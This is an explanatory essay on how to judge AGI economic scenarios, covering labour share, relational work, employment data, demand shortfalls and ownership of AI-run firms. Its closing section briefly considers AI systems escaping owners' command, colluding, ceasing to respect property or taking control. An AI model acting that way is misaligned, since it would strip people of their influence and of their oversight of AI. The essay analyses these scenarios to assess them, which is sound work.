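Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replicate everyone's work, and A is the output per unit of computing power. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replicate her work, which is the opportunity cost of that computing power. Once the economy reaches this stage, more computing power raises output but not her wage. People doing supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less than it would cost to replicate that work, since otherwise firms would automate it.

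The labour share is H / (Q + H), which approaches zero as Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ (a 2023 figure). Eight billion brains would then have between 80,000 and 8 million times the capacity of those computers. If computing capacity doubled every year, computers would catch up in roughly 16 to 23 years, and the labour share in the formula would be 50%. Ten years later it would be about 0.1%. These timings are only illustrative, because an AI system may need far more or far less computing than a brain to do the same job.

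### Why wages can rise while the labour share collapses

Wages can rise even when the labour share falls close to zero. If an economy grows from $100 to $10,000 while total wages grow from $60 to $90, the labour share falls from 60% to 0.9%, but workers earn 50% more.

Restrepo shows that, under certain conditions, total wages can't fall below their level before AGI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things as before, they could earn their old wages. In an efficient economy, the group must therefore be worth at least that much outside the zone.

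The argument works only if nothing is scarce except human skill and computing power. Suppose a farmer rents an acre and grows $50,000 worth of food on it. If a data centre offers $45,000 a year for the same acre, her landlord will want that much from her too, and she keeps only $5,000. The zone without AI doesn't protect her, because she needs land to work there. Restrepo accepts this, but argues that wages and income from land combined would still rise, and that people own the land. That helps the landlord, but not a tenant who owns no property.

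The result also applies to workers as a group, so some can lose while others gain. If computing power is the main constraint, firms automate gradually, people move to their remaining tasks, and pay in each occupation falls only for limited periods. If computing power is plentiful but no one yet knows how to automate a task, wages can drop suddenly once someone works it out. Until then, workers who do the last tasks that AI can't do may earn unusually high wages, so a scenario can coherently show electricians getting rich shortly before robots replace them.

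Restrepo's result about the labour share isn't unusual. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell writes that the labour share falls towards zero in every canonical model of automation and growth if automation goes far enough. He compares this to non-Italians collectively earning more than Italians. If machines can do everything people can and greatly outnumber them, the machines' owners will receive most of the income.

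### Work that buyers want a person to do

All these caps assume that buyers will accept a machine's work if it is good enough. Restrepo makes this assumption explicit. He thinks an AI therapist that knew you perfectly, never got tired and was always available could make up for the missing human touch. But some buyers may specifically want a human, which no amount of computing power can provide.

In *What will be scarce?*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas expects this relational work to take a growing share of spending as AI makes other things cheap. He compares the change to the decline of farming. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2% do now, although people don't eat less. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much of it, so they spent their extra income on other things.

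Imas mainly relies on evidence about how spending changes with income. A 2021 study by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri attributes over 75% of this kind of change in the economy to people getting richer, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. In a 2022 US survey, the richest fifth of households spent 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was much larger for things like eating out, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer also finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services.

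This is good evidence that rich people buy more services, but weaker evidence that they want a human to provide them. A restaurant bill also pays for food and rent, and parents who hire a tutor may want better exam results. Until recently, they couldn't buy a machine that taught as well as a tutor.

An experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel tests the preference more directly. Participants bid for physical art prints that the researchers described as involving different amounts of AI. Offering only one copy of a work instead of many raised its value by 44% if it was human-made, but by only 21% if it was AI-generated. People seem to think anyone could reproduce AI art. But art buyers care about originality more than most customers do, so the result may not apply to nursing or childcare.

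Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch* points to jobs that people still do even though the technology to automate them has long existed. Imas gives the example of Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer staff, decided this was a mistake, and is now hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive credited handwritten notes on cups, but also ceramic cups and better seats, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from the staff.

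Trammell objects, in a comment on Imas's essay, that new inventions can cancel the effect. Rich people have spent relatively more on human-made things since the Dark Ages, and we are hundreds of times richer now, yet we spend almost nothing on human performers. In the meantime, people invented other things to buy. According to Trammell, you can't predict the budget of an American who earns $40,000 today from what a medieval lord spent on servants and musicians. Tom Cunningham similarly notes in *Taking AGI Literally* that people have been replacing local tailors and musicians with catalogues and recordings for 200 years.

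Imas replies that most households in the past had to choose the cheaper product because they were still short of basic goods. His claim is also weaker than the one Trammell rejects. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, and argues only that it won't fall to zero and that relational work will remain a substantial part of rich economies.

Both could be partly right. Suppose a household's income grows from $50,000 to $200,000, and the share it spends on relational work doubles from 20% to 40%. Its spending on that work rises from $10,000 to $80,000. If new machine-made products instead push the share down to 10%, the household still spends $20,000, twice as much as before. Trammell's objection is therefore a serious problem for predictions about the labour share, but relational workers may still earn more if households like this one have the extra income.

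### How long people and AI need each other

Krier's case for human work begins with jobs that people and AI do together. He thinks replacing people will take longer than enthusiasts expect, because firms also need robots, products suited to local laws and customs, and ways to organise this intelligence. As long as a person with AI does even slightly better than AI alone, firms have a reason to employ the person.

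Working with AI can make someone more valuable for a while. Suppose a project has ten steps that each take an engineer an hour. If AI does nine of them almost instantly, she can finish ten projects in the time one used to take, and her work on the remaining step becomes the scarce part of each project. But if AI learns to do that step as well as she does, clients no longer need her. Krier's argument is therefore strongest when the remaining steps are hard to automate, or when people keep inventing new ones. He expects new wants and problems to keep appearing.

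The economist Daniel Susskind starts from the harder case, in which machines are better at every economically useful task. He gives three reasons why people might still have work:

- General equilibrium limits: it is wasteful to leave people idle, so they do the tasks in which they have a comparative advantage.
- Preference limits: people may want a human to do something because they find it beautiful, admire the achievement, or want someone who can actually feel what they feel.
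- Moral limits: people may believe that a human ought to make certain decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or firing a weapon.

Susskind doesn't think any of these guarantees a good income. Comparative advantage can leave people crowded into a shrinking set of badly paid tasks. Preferences can change, especially if the machine is much better, and few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine got far better results. He thinks moral limits are more robust for people who object to an automated decision regardless of its quality, but that even they may reconsider.

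His example of chess supports both sides. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which people teamed up with computers. For a time, people thought such a team could beat a computer alone, but it is no longer clear that the human adds anything. People still like watching humans play, however, and chess between humans is more popular than it has been for decades.

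Moral limits might also preserve fewer jobs than they seem to. If a lawyer used to spend ten hours on a case and now needs only one minute to approve the AI's work, she can handle 600 cases in the time one used to take. Unless people bring far more cases, most of her colleagues will have to find other work.

Mowshowitz accepts much of Krier's account for the next 10 to 20 years, but expects unemployment to rise steadily in the second half of that period. People who lose their jobs to AI now can often move to work that was previously not worth paying for. Later, he argues, AI will do that new work from the start. He also accepts that some people will earn a living from work that customers specifically want a human to do, but doubts there will be enough of it for everyone, particularly since it is unclear who will still have money to pay for it.

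Krier's reply about endless wants doesn't really answer this, because AI could satisfy the new wants too. But Mowshowitz doesn't calculate how many jobs would remain. Imas counts nearly 50 million Americans in the broad group of jobs he considers relational, out of roughly 160 million jobs. To employ everyone, those sectors would have to more than triple in size or share the work through much shorter hours. Growth on that scale would move more than two-thirds of American workers into different sectors, a larger share than has left farming since 1900. On Mowshowitz's timeline, that change might have to happen within a couple of decades.

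### What employment data show so far

The most detailed evidence comes from a study of millions of American workers by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which uses records from the payroll company ADP. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, includes data up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations highly exposed to AI is about 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. A year earlier, the gap was 15%.

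The 19% gap measures how far employment of young people in the exposed group has fallen behind that in the less exposed group, not the share who lost their jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the exposed group and grew by about 10% in the less exposed group. If both had started with 100 workers, one would now have 89 and the other 110, and 89 is 19% less than 110. Most of the adjustment seems to come from firms hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and base pay has changed less than employment.

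The pattern is consistent with AI being the cause. Declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. One possible reason is that AI is good at applying textbook knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, but is worse at replacing knowledge gained through years of practice.

Others blame remote work. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring started to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* adds that unemployment has also risen among young workers without degrees, although they are much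 less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after controlling for exposure to remote work and excluding technology firms. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. They present their results as descriptive patterns, not estimates of what AI caused. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures showing that 5.6% of recent US graduates as a whole were unemployed and 42% were underemployed in the second quarter of 2026, but these figures don't identify the cause.

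Census figures suggest that most American firms don't yet use AI. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) and *AI and Employment* (Alex Tabarrok, 2026) report on the Census Bureau's survey of businesses, in which the share using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. The bureau changed its question in November 2025, as *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) notes, so comparisons with earlier answers can mislead. The survey also counts firms, so one that uses AI for an occasional email may count the same as one that has automated half its work.

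These data can't show what AGI would do to wages, because they come from an economy in which AI still can't do most whole jobs. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) reports that expert judges rated GPT-5.4's work on a set of professional tasks as good as or better than a human professional's 83% of the time. But in a test of longer freelance projects, the best system as of March 2026 completed only about 4% of them to a human standard. Developers have released stronger models since then, but employment figures up to June mostly reflect systems that people still had to direct and correct.

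Good employment figures would not refute a scenario about AGI either. Handloom weavers in Lancashire benefited when machines took over spinning, because there was more yarn to weave, and Econlib describes plenty of jobs for young apprentices. Then mechanised looms spread, and both wages and employment in hand-weaving fell sharply, as Tawil notes. Someone who studied only the years between the two inventions would have concluded that machines were good for weavers.

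## Check whether production needs human buyers

People who lose their wages stop buying things. Critics often conclude that a scenario in which AI replaces all workers contradicts itself, because firms would have nobody left to sell to. Others share the premise but predict that firms will replace everyone anyway and the economy will collapse.

To judge a scenario, a reader needs to know who buys the output once most wages are gone. If nobody does, the reader also needs to know whether the lack of buyers would make any firm keep its workers.

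### From Martin Ford to Citrini Research

Martin Ford, who writes about automation, argued in *The Lights in the Tunnel* that an economy built on mass production must decline once machines do most jobs, because the people who need jobs for income are also the people who buy the products. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in *Who Owns the Future?* that the economy would shrink because most people couldn't buy what technology could produce.

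In February 2026, Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026) turned the idea into a detailed scenario. Citrini, which writes for investors, presents the essay as a memo from June 2028 looking back on a crisis. Citrini calls it a scenario, not a prediction, but Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that it had gripped Wall Street within a week.

In the scenario, AI gets better at office work, so companies lay off staff and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to consumers lose revenue and replace more staff to protect their profits. Citrini says this loop has "no natural brake". By June 2028, US unemployment is 10.2%, the S&P 500 share index is 38% below its peak, and the labour share has fallen from 56% to 46% in four years.

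Citrini argues that companies can have a reason to keep spending on AI even when sales are weak, because replacing employees with AI can lower their total costs. In its example, a company used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million.

The layoffs also hit people who spend a lot. According to Citrini Research, the top 10% of American earners account for more than half of consumer spending, and a 2% fall in white-collar employment would cut discretionary spending by 3 to 4%. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, which pushes down other drivers' pay. Well-paid borrowers then struggle to pay their mortgages, while Congress argues about how to help.

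The payroll data described earlier show no widespread job losses up to June 2026, so they don't support the idea that the spiral has already begun. They don't refute Citrini's scenario either, because its recession arrives in 2027.

### How output can fall while machines improve

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas asks what would have to be true for this kind of story to work. He begins with an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts, using nets and ladders that belong to 10 owners. The workers spend everything they earn. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more.

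Suppose someone invents nets that catch fish by themselves, and the fishermen go to work in the coconut groves. Fish becomes cheap, and the workers may be better off than before. Then someone invents an automatic coconut harvester. The workers have no other jobs to move to, so they earn nothing and buy nothing. The machines could produce 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200 in total, so most of the machines stand idle.

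In the model that Imas builds from this parable, firms produce only what someone will buy, however much they could produce. Output depends on two numbers. Baseline consumption, B, is what people buy regardless of their current income. The other number, m, is the marginal propensity to consume for the economy as a whole, averaged across workers and owners according to how much of the income each group gets. Output is then

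Y = B / (1 − m).

Suppose B is $38 and m is 0.62. The people who receive the first $38 spend 62% of it, or $23.56. Whoever receives that spends 62% of it, and so on. All this spending adds up to $38 / (1 − 0.62) = $100.

The 0.62 assumes that workers get 60% of income and spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, while owners get 40% and spend 20 cents. AGI then cuts workers' share to 5%. Prices fall by 30%, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline consumption rises only to $40.

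| | Before AGI | After AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 60% | 5% |
| m | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62 | 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.235 |
| Baseline consumption | $38 | $40 |
| Output | 38 / 0.38 = $100 | 40 / 0.765 ≈ $52 |

Output drops by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

The formula also shows how much would have to change to avoid this. The following figures are additional arithmetic and don't come from Imas. With a labour share of 5%, baseline consumption would have to double to about $76.50 to keep output at $100. If it rises by less, there is a labour share below which output falls:

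| Baseline consumption after AGI | Output falls if the labour share is below |
|---|---|
| $40 | 57% |
| $50 | 43% |
| $60 | 29% |
| $76.50 | 5% |

Imas's claim that the labour share may have to collapse before the economy shrinks holds in the lower rows of the table, but not in his own example. With baseline consumption of $40, output starts to fall once the labour share drops from 60% to below 57%. So the result depends at least as much on whether people want more things as on how many lose their jobs.

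Transfers help, but they have to be very large. Suppose the government moves 30% of all income from owners to workers. Workers then have 35% of income, m rises to 0.445, and output is 40 / 0.555, or about $72. Getting back to $100 would take a transfer of about 52% of all income. (This is also additional arithmetic, and it assumes that the tax itself doesn't discourage production.)

The example doesn't specify who does the $40 of baseline spending. After AGI, workers earn only about $2.60 of the $52. If they pay for their share of the baseline from savings or borrowing, they can't continue for long, and output would fall further when they stop.

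### What happens to the money owners save

The simple version of the model has no investment, so money that owners save drops out of it. In reality, owners might lend it to a firm that builds a power station, and the builders' pay would count as demand too. If saving goes up, interest rates should fall until firms want to invest the extra money.

Imas therefore adds investment to the model. Investment makes up 15% of output before AGI, but would have to exceed 50% afterwards to keep output at 100. He considers that unrealistic unless firms find many more profitable things to build. Interest rates can't fall without limit, and a firm that expects no customers may not want a new factory even if it can borrow for free. Without that rise in investment, output falls to about 37.

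Setting baseline consumption at 23 roughly reproduces these numbers. Before AGI, baseline consumption of 23, further consumption of 62 and investment of 15 add up to 100. After AGI, further consumption would be only 23.5 at an income of 100, which leaves a gap of 53.5 for investment to fill. If firms instead keep investing 15% of whatever they produce, output is 23 / (1 − 0.235 − 0.15), or about 37. Including investment in the calculation thus makes the slump deeper, because firms build less when they sell less.

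Even so, Imas doesn't expect AGI to shrink the economy. He thinks people will probably keep an advantage in some work for a long time, so the labour share won't fall this far this fast. He expects political pressure to produce benefits, shorter working weeks or a public investment fund well before output starts to fall. He also doubts that people will run out of wants. Air conditioning, foreign travel and video games were once new things to want, and AGI might add life extension or personal AI companions.

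His best example of satiation, artificial light, is less clear than it looks. In 1800, lighting a home cost a day's wage, and by the 1990s the real price had fallen by a factor of 40,000. People didn't buy 40,000 times as much light, but a commenter on the essay replied that consumption per person had still grown about 13,000-fold. If that is even roughly right, people kept finding uses for light long after they had enough to read by.

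Weak demand can still slow growth. Forecasts that consider only what AI could produce may be too high if the income goes to people who spend little of it.

### Why firms might not stop

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that firms would not hold back from layoffs even if they could all see that layoffs destroy demand, because each firm keeps all the savings from its own layoffs but bears only a small part of the lost demand. Most of its former workers' spending went to other firms.

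Suppose ten equal firms each have one job they could automate. The worker costs $100 and the AI costs $40, so a firm saves $60 by replacing her. She would have spent $80 of her wage on the ten firms' products, and she finds no other income. Each firm therefore loses $8 in sales whenever any one of them automates. The table shows how one firm's profit changes:

| | The other nine keep their workers | The other nine automate |
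|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its worker | $0 | −$72 |
| This firm automates | +$52 | −$20 |

Each firm is $52 better off if it automates, whatever the others do. So all ten automate, and each ends up $20 worse off than if none had. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise not to automate doesn't solve it, since every firm gains by breaking the promise.

The argument that companies won't fire their own customers is therefore weak, because it treats thousands of firms as one. A monopolist would bear the whole $80 loss and keep its worker, but a firm with many rivals bears only a small share of the demand it destroys. In this model, competition therefore increases excessive automation.

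Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas then compare several remedies. A universal basic income gives households the same amount whether or not a firm automates, so if it added $10 to every number in the table, the $52 advantage would stay the same. Taxing profits doesn't change the choice either, because the more profitable option stays more profitable after the tax. A tax of $72 on each automated job would work, since the firm would then pay for the sales its rivals lose.

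Payments that go only to people who lose their jobs would also make a difference. If wage insurance restored half the lost spending, total sales would fall by $40 per job instead of $80. All ten firms would still automate, but each would gain $20. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat these payments separately from a basic income, and say their results aren't a verdict on every basic-income scheme.

The trap for owners also depends on AI being fairly expensive. If the AI in the example costs $10 instead of $40, each firm saves $90 per job, and when all ten automate, each gains $10. The workers are as badly off as before, but the owners as a group no longer have a reason to regret the layoffs. The formulas in *The AI Layoff Trap* also make full automation the best outcome for owners as a group if AI is cheap and automation is easy to carry out. That matters for AGI scenarios, where AI is usually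 very cheap.

The model also doesn't account for where all the money goes. Of the $100 that used to be a wage, $60 now goes to the firm's owner and $40 to the company that supplies the AI. If both spent 80% of it on the ten firms' products, as the worker did, demand wouldn't fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider owners who spend part of their profits, and find that this narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them collectively, but doesn't close it under the conditions they consider plausible. They don't include any increase in the AI supplier's spending as firms automate.

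Their model has one sector and one period. They argue that the problem would probably be worse in a more realistic version, because layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They say they have found a structural vulnerability, not a crisis already under way. Mass layoffs together with falling profits would be the sign to watch for.

### "Robots Are Us": when people save too little

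An older paper, *Robots Are Us* (2015), by Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and two co-authors, also describes technology that leaves people poorer. Its model relies on a mechanism other than a lack of buyers, although one of the four introduces the paper in Goodman Institute's *Are Robots Eating Our Lunch?* (2017) with the familiar question of who will buy what companies produce if nobody has good work.

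As Imas explains it, the economy produces "corn", meaning goods that firms can make with machines and software, and "prayers", meaning services that only people can provide. Some workers write software and the others provide these services. People work when young, save part of their wages, and live on those savings when old. Their savings pay for the economy's machines and buildings.

Software then starts to last longer. At first programmers benefit because their code keeps its value for years. But old code accumulates and competes with new code. Once a chess program beats every human, for example, nobody needs to pay for a better one. Programmers move into services and push down wages there, so young people save less. The next generation has fewer machines to work with, which lowers wages again.

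In one simulation, people save little and the lifetime of software increases sharply. National income first rises by 7.8%, then falls to 4.2% below where it started. Wages fall by 25% and the stock of physical capital by 65%. With a much higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off.

*Robots Are Us* doesn't support the claim that firms will run out of customers. In it, young people save too little to maintain the capital stock, whereas in the demand models owners save too much and nobody turns the savings into spending. A text that cites both as proof of the same danger has probably missed this difference. The remedies can conflict too, because the demand models call for paying people who will spend the money, and *Robots Are Us* calls for paying people who will save it. Imas thinks wider ownership of capital could help with both problems, since it gives families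 income to spend and assets to keep.

The decline is also too slow to support a scenario with a crash in 2028. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so a government would have decades to respond.

### Where does the money go?

Critics of Citrini attack different assumptions, so a reply that works against one version of the argument may leave another intact.

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, objects to Citrini's term "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the economy. Every dollar of output is someone's income. If the labour share falls from 56% to 46%, the lost ten percentage points go to owners, who spend some of the money and save the rest. Those savings can pay for investment, such as the data centres that technology companies keep building in Citrini's scenario.

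*The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Flight, 2026), from the large trading firm Citadel Securities, makes a similar objection. It argues that AI can cause a lasting contraction only if labour income falls without a compensating rise in investment, government transfers or demand from abroad.

This is a good test for any scenario. If output rises from $100 to $110 while household spending falls from $70 to $50, other spending must have doubled from $30 to $60, and the author should say who is spending the money. Citrini fails this test in places. Its memo has real GDP falling in 2027, which is consistent with weak spending, but in 2028 it still says "the output is still there".

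The rule that all output is someone's income excludes ghost output, but it doesn't show that output will stay high. In Imas's example, output falls from $100 to $52 after AGI, yet every dollar of it is still someone's income, and spending still equals income.

Showing that requires explaining why investment or owners' spending would fill the gap. Flight puts AI investment at about $650 billion, or 2% of US GDP, in early 2026. If household spending fell from 70% of GDP to 50%, AI investment would have to grow elevenfold, from 2% to 22%, to make up the whole difference. Other kinds of investment could help, but data centres alone seem unlikely to replace the mass market within two years.

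### Do falling prices act as a brake?

Albrecht also says that prices act as a natural brake on Citrini's loop. When AI makes a service cheaper, people buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and employed more tellers. Mowshowitz adds that companies won't keep paying $70 for AI that replaces $100 of labour. He expects the cost to fall to $7 and then to 70 cents, so that customers gain most of the difference.

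This reply rejects Imas's assumption that people already have nearly all they want. His model includes lower prices, but they barely raise baseline consumption. As the table above shows, if cheaper goods raised baseline consumption to $60 instead of $40, output wouldn't fall until the labour share dropped below 29%.

It works less well against *The AI Layoff Trap*, where prices already fall until firms have sold everything they make, yet firms still automate more than is good for them. Falling wages weaken the incentive to automate, since replacing a worker saves less. But if wages have to fall almost to the cost of the AI before firms stop, the workers who keep their jobs are poor too.

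Debt is another problem, because lower prices don't reduce what people owe. Suppose a household earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 on its mortgage, leaving $4,000. If its income and all prices fall by 25%, it earns $4,500 and has $2,500 left after the mortgage, which buys what $3,333 used to buy. The household can afford about 17% less, even though its income fell no more than prices did. Albrecht's argument therefore doesn't resolve Citrini's concern about mortgages, though prices would have to fall broadly for this to happen.

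The speed of displacement matters too. Albrecht points out that the United States has about 160 million workers and 6 million firms, and that a hospital can't replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review. Citrini generalises from software companies to the whole economy. Two months after his first reply, Flight (2026) argued in *The Economics of Intelligence* that shortages of computing power and electricity would limit how widely AI can displace workers. Both arguments are stronger against a crisis in 2028 than against one in 2045, because by 2045 firms could have built the power stations and the hospital might have capable robots.

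### Would governments replace the lost spending?

Mowshowitz thinks a government that stayed in control could fix a shortage of demand fairly easily by sending people money, which it could create if necessary. During the Covid pandemic, governments paid people while the economy was producing less, which pushed prices up. In Citrini's scenario, AI increases what the economy can produce and prices are under pressure to fall, so large payments carry less risk of inflation. They would also help the indebted household by keeping its income from falling in dollar terms.

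Policy probably wouldn't stay the same while tens of millions of people lost income. In Citrini's scenario, politicians propose direct payments to displaced workers and a public claim on AI profits, but they are still arguing about both in mid-2028. A two-year delay is believable, but a scenario in which an elected government does nothing for twenty years while most voters can't pay their bills needs more explanation.

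The payments might also have to be much larger than any current welfare programme. In Imas's example, even transferring 30% of national income left output 28% below its starting point. They would not need to be as large if owners spent more or firms invested more.

Imas prefers a public fund that owns shares and pays dividends to every citizen, as the Alaska Permanent Fund does with oil money. He thinks people shouldn't be able to sell their stakes, because some would sell out of bad judgement or urgent need and end up with neither wages nor capital. Such a fund would sustain demand without needing a new vote each year, but the government has to create it while it still has the power to acquire the shares.

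Mowshowitz still expects AI that capable to take control, which would be a much bigger problem for people than a lack of demand. But his argument shows that a shortage of buyers has a known solution. Whether anyone would use it to help the public depends on who governs.

### If owners can replace the mass market

The most convincing replies to Citrini are that owners will spend their new income and that firms will invest it. But if those replies are right, the economy no longer needs most people as customers.

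In Imas's example, with a labour share of 5% and baseline consumption of $40, suppose the owners find enough new things to want that they spend about 58 cents of each extra dollar instead of 20. Then m is back to 0.6, and output is 40 / (1 − 0.6) = $100. The economy hasn't shrunk, but workers' income has fallen from $60 to $5. (This arithmetic isn't Imas's either.)

Firms would then sell mainly to the remaining rich buyers, much as in Drago and Laine's scenario. By Citrini's figure, the bottom 90% of American earners already account for less than half of consumer spending. A firm that makes cheap washing machines would still lose most of its market, and other businesses might take years to grow in its place, possibly with a recession in the meantime. But a recession caused by firms changing what they make can end without most people regaining their incomes.

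Investment can't replace final buyers forever, because a factory is worth building only if someone eventually buys what it makes. Albrecht quotes a version of this point against Citrini, that investing in AI makes sense only if there is income to buy what the AI produces. That income doesn't have to belong to millions of households. A few very rich people or a government could have it, and AI systems might eventually spend on their own account.

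Cheap goods would protect people better than their role as customers does, but families would still need some income. Imas notes that prices won't fall to zero even if labour is free, because energy, land and raw materials remain scarce.

The objection that nobody would be left to buy therefore doesn't show that people would be safe. If nothing can replace their spending, the economy slumps, and firms may keep laying people off because each firm loses only a little by doing so. If spending by owners and investors can replace it, production continues without them. Critics undermine their own case if they tell Ford that firms need mass consumers and tell Citrini that owners' spending will prevent a slump.

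The business case for benefits also depends on firms needing the mass market. While they do, their owners have a selfish reason to support payments to people without wages, because much of the money comes back as sales. Once owners and investors can keep the economy going by themselves, the payments cost them money and bring little in return. A family without wages could still live well if it owned shares or could vote itself part of the profits, but the firms wouldn't need it as a customer.

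## Check whether human owners stay in command

A firm with no workers and few ordinary customers still has shareholders. If its AI systems do as the shareholders want, the profits go to people, and those people choose what to buy and whom to put on the board. A scenario in which humanity loses control of the economy therefore has to include how the owners lost control of their firms. Some scenarios leave this out and move directly from people losing their wages to people losing their influence.

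A reader can check a scenario by following one dollar of profit and asking who has a right to it, who decides whether to pay it out, and who could force the firm to pay.

### The ownership objection

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives the fullest version of the objection. Collins's *A gradual disempowerment reading list* credits that piece to Davidson. Its claim that income from capital would go to people appeared earlier. Davidson adds that owners could keep their place in the new economy without understanding it, because very capable AI systems could invest for them, much as venture capitalists invest for their clients today.

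Suppose a family owns 1% of a company that makes $1 billion a year in profit and has no employees. The family decides whether to spend its $10 million share each year or use it to buy more shares, even if it doesn't understand any of the company's decisions. If the directors waste the profit on something no shareholder wants, the shareholders can replace them.

Davidson thinks three forces would protect such owners: AI systems that do what people ask, people's wealth, and their formal positions in companies and governments. He doubts that competition would overpower all three. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so few people would have to agree on limits. They would also deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. Truthful AI advisers could warn them that they were about to lose power, and because the process is gradual, they would have time to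 act.

He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though engineers have solved alignment are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He doesn't derive this number from a model.

Cowen makes a similar objection, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. Cowen expects ownership of AI to be fairly decentralised. He also doubts that AI systems in China and America would collude against people, so he thinks checks and balances will last. Mowshowitz replies that the original disempowerment argument doesn't depend on collusion.

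### Few owners or no human owners

The ownership objection is about whether any people stay in command, not how many. Writers often use "human disempowerment" both for scenarios where a few thousand families own nearly everything and for scenarios where no person is in command, including those who used to be the richest. The two kinds of scenario need different evidence.

Davidson's objection is compatible with an oligarchy, so saying that humans will still own the AI does not rebut a warning about one. It is also a mistake to cite rising inequality as evidence that AI systems are taking over, because the usual measure of inequality, the Gini coefficient, compares people only with each other. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. If AI systems came to direct 90% of the world's wealth and people shared the other 10% equally, the Gini coefficient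 would be 0.

| Argument | Does it suggest that a few owners gain power over everyone else? | Does it suggest that all people lose power? |
|---|---|---|
| Wages disappear | Yes, because most people own little capital | Not by itself |
| Rich owners save more and earn higher returns | Yes | No |
| Governments no longer need citizens as workers or soldiers | Yes | Only if rulers lose command too |
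| AI systems serve institutions rather than the people who lead them | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Competition punishes owners who supervise their AI | Yes, if the AI stays loyal to the owners who delegate | Yes, if it doesn't |
| AI systems stop respecting property | No | Yes |

An elite could also take power from everyone else and then lose it to AI. Davidson thinks the second step is hard to argue for, because a small elite should coordinate more easily than a large public. But the elite would also have fewer people to help it if it made a mistake.

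### Who owns capital after full automation

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) works out how concentrated ownership could become. It starts from economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

They think Piketty was wrong about the past. When the number of hammers grows faster than the number of workers, each extra hammer earns less and each worker earns more. The owners' growing wealth thus raises wages and limits their own share of income, which has stayed between about 20% and 40% in developed countries. Robots that can do all the work would remove this limit because they could use the extra hammers, and a person's income would then depend on what she owned.

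In the United States, the Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and apparently over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no shares in 2022. If everyone's wealth were in the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income Gini to about 0.75. The highest income Gini recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

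Richer and poorer households own different mixes of assets, however. Real estate makes up about half of the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and an ordinary house doesn't help produce robots. Trammell and Patel expect shares in firms, especially young private ones, to gain much more value. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. Large investors can afford to investigate a firm whose value lies in secret technology, while small investors mostly can't invest in it.

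Differences in saving and returns then compound. Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10% a year and saves half of it. Another has $100 million, earns 12% and saves 90%. The first fortune grows by 5% a year and the second by 10.8%. After 50 years, the richer family has about 1,470 times as much wealth as the poorer one, up from 100 times. The poorer family's wealth has still grown more than elevenfold.

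In the replies to Davidson, one of Kulveit's co-authors cites legal barriers to investing as a reason to doubt that people could live off investments. In 2025, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson answers that this helps the people who are allowed to invest, and reduces the influence of both AI systems and everyone else. The barrier therefore supports a scenario with few owners, but gives little support to one with no human owners.

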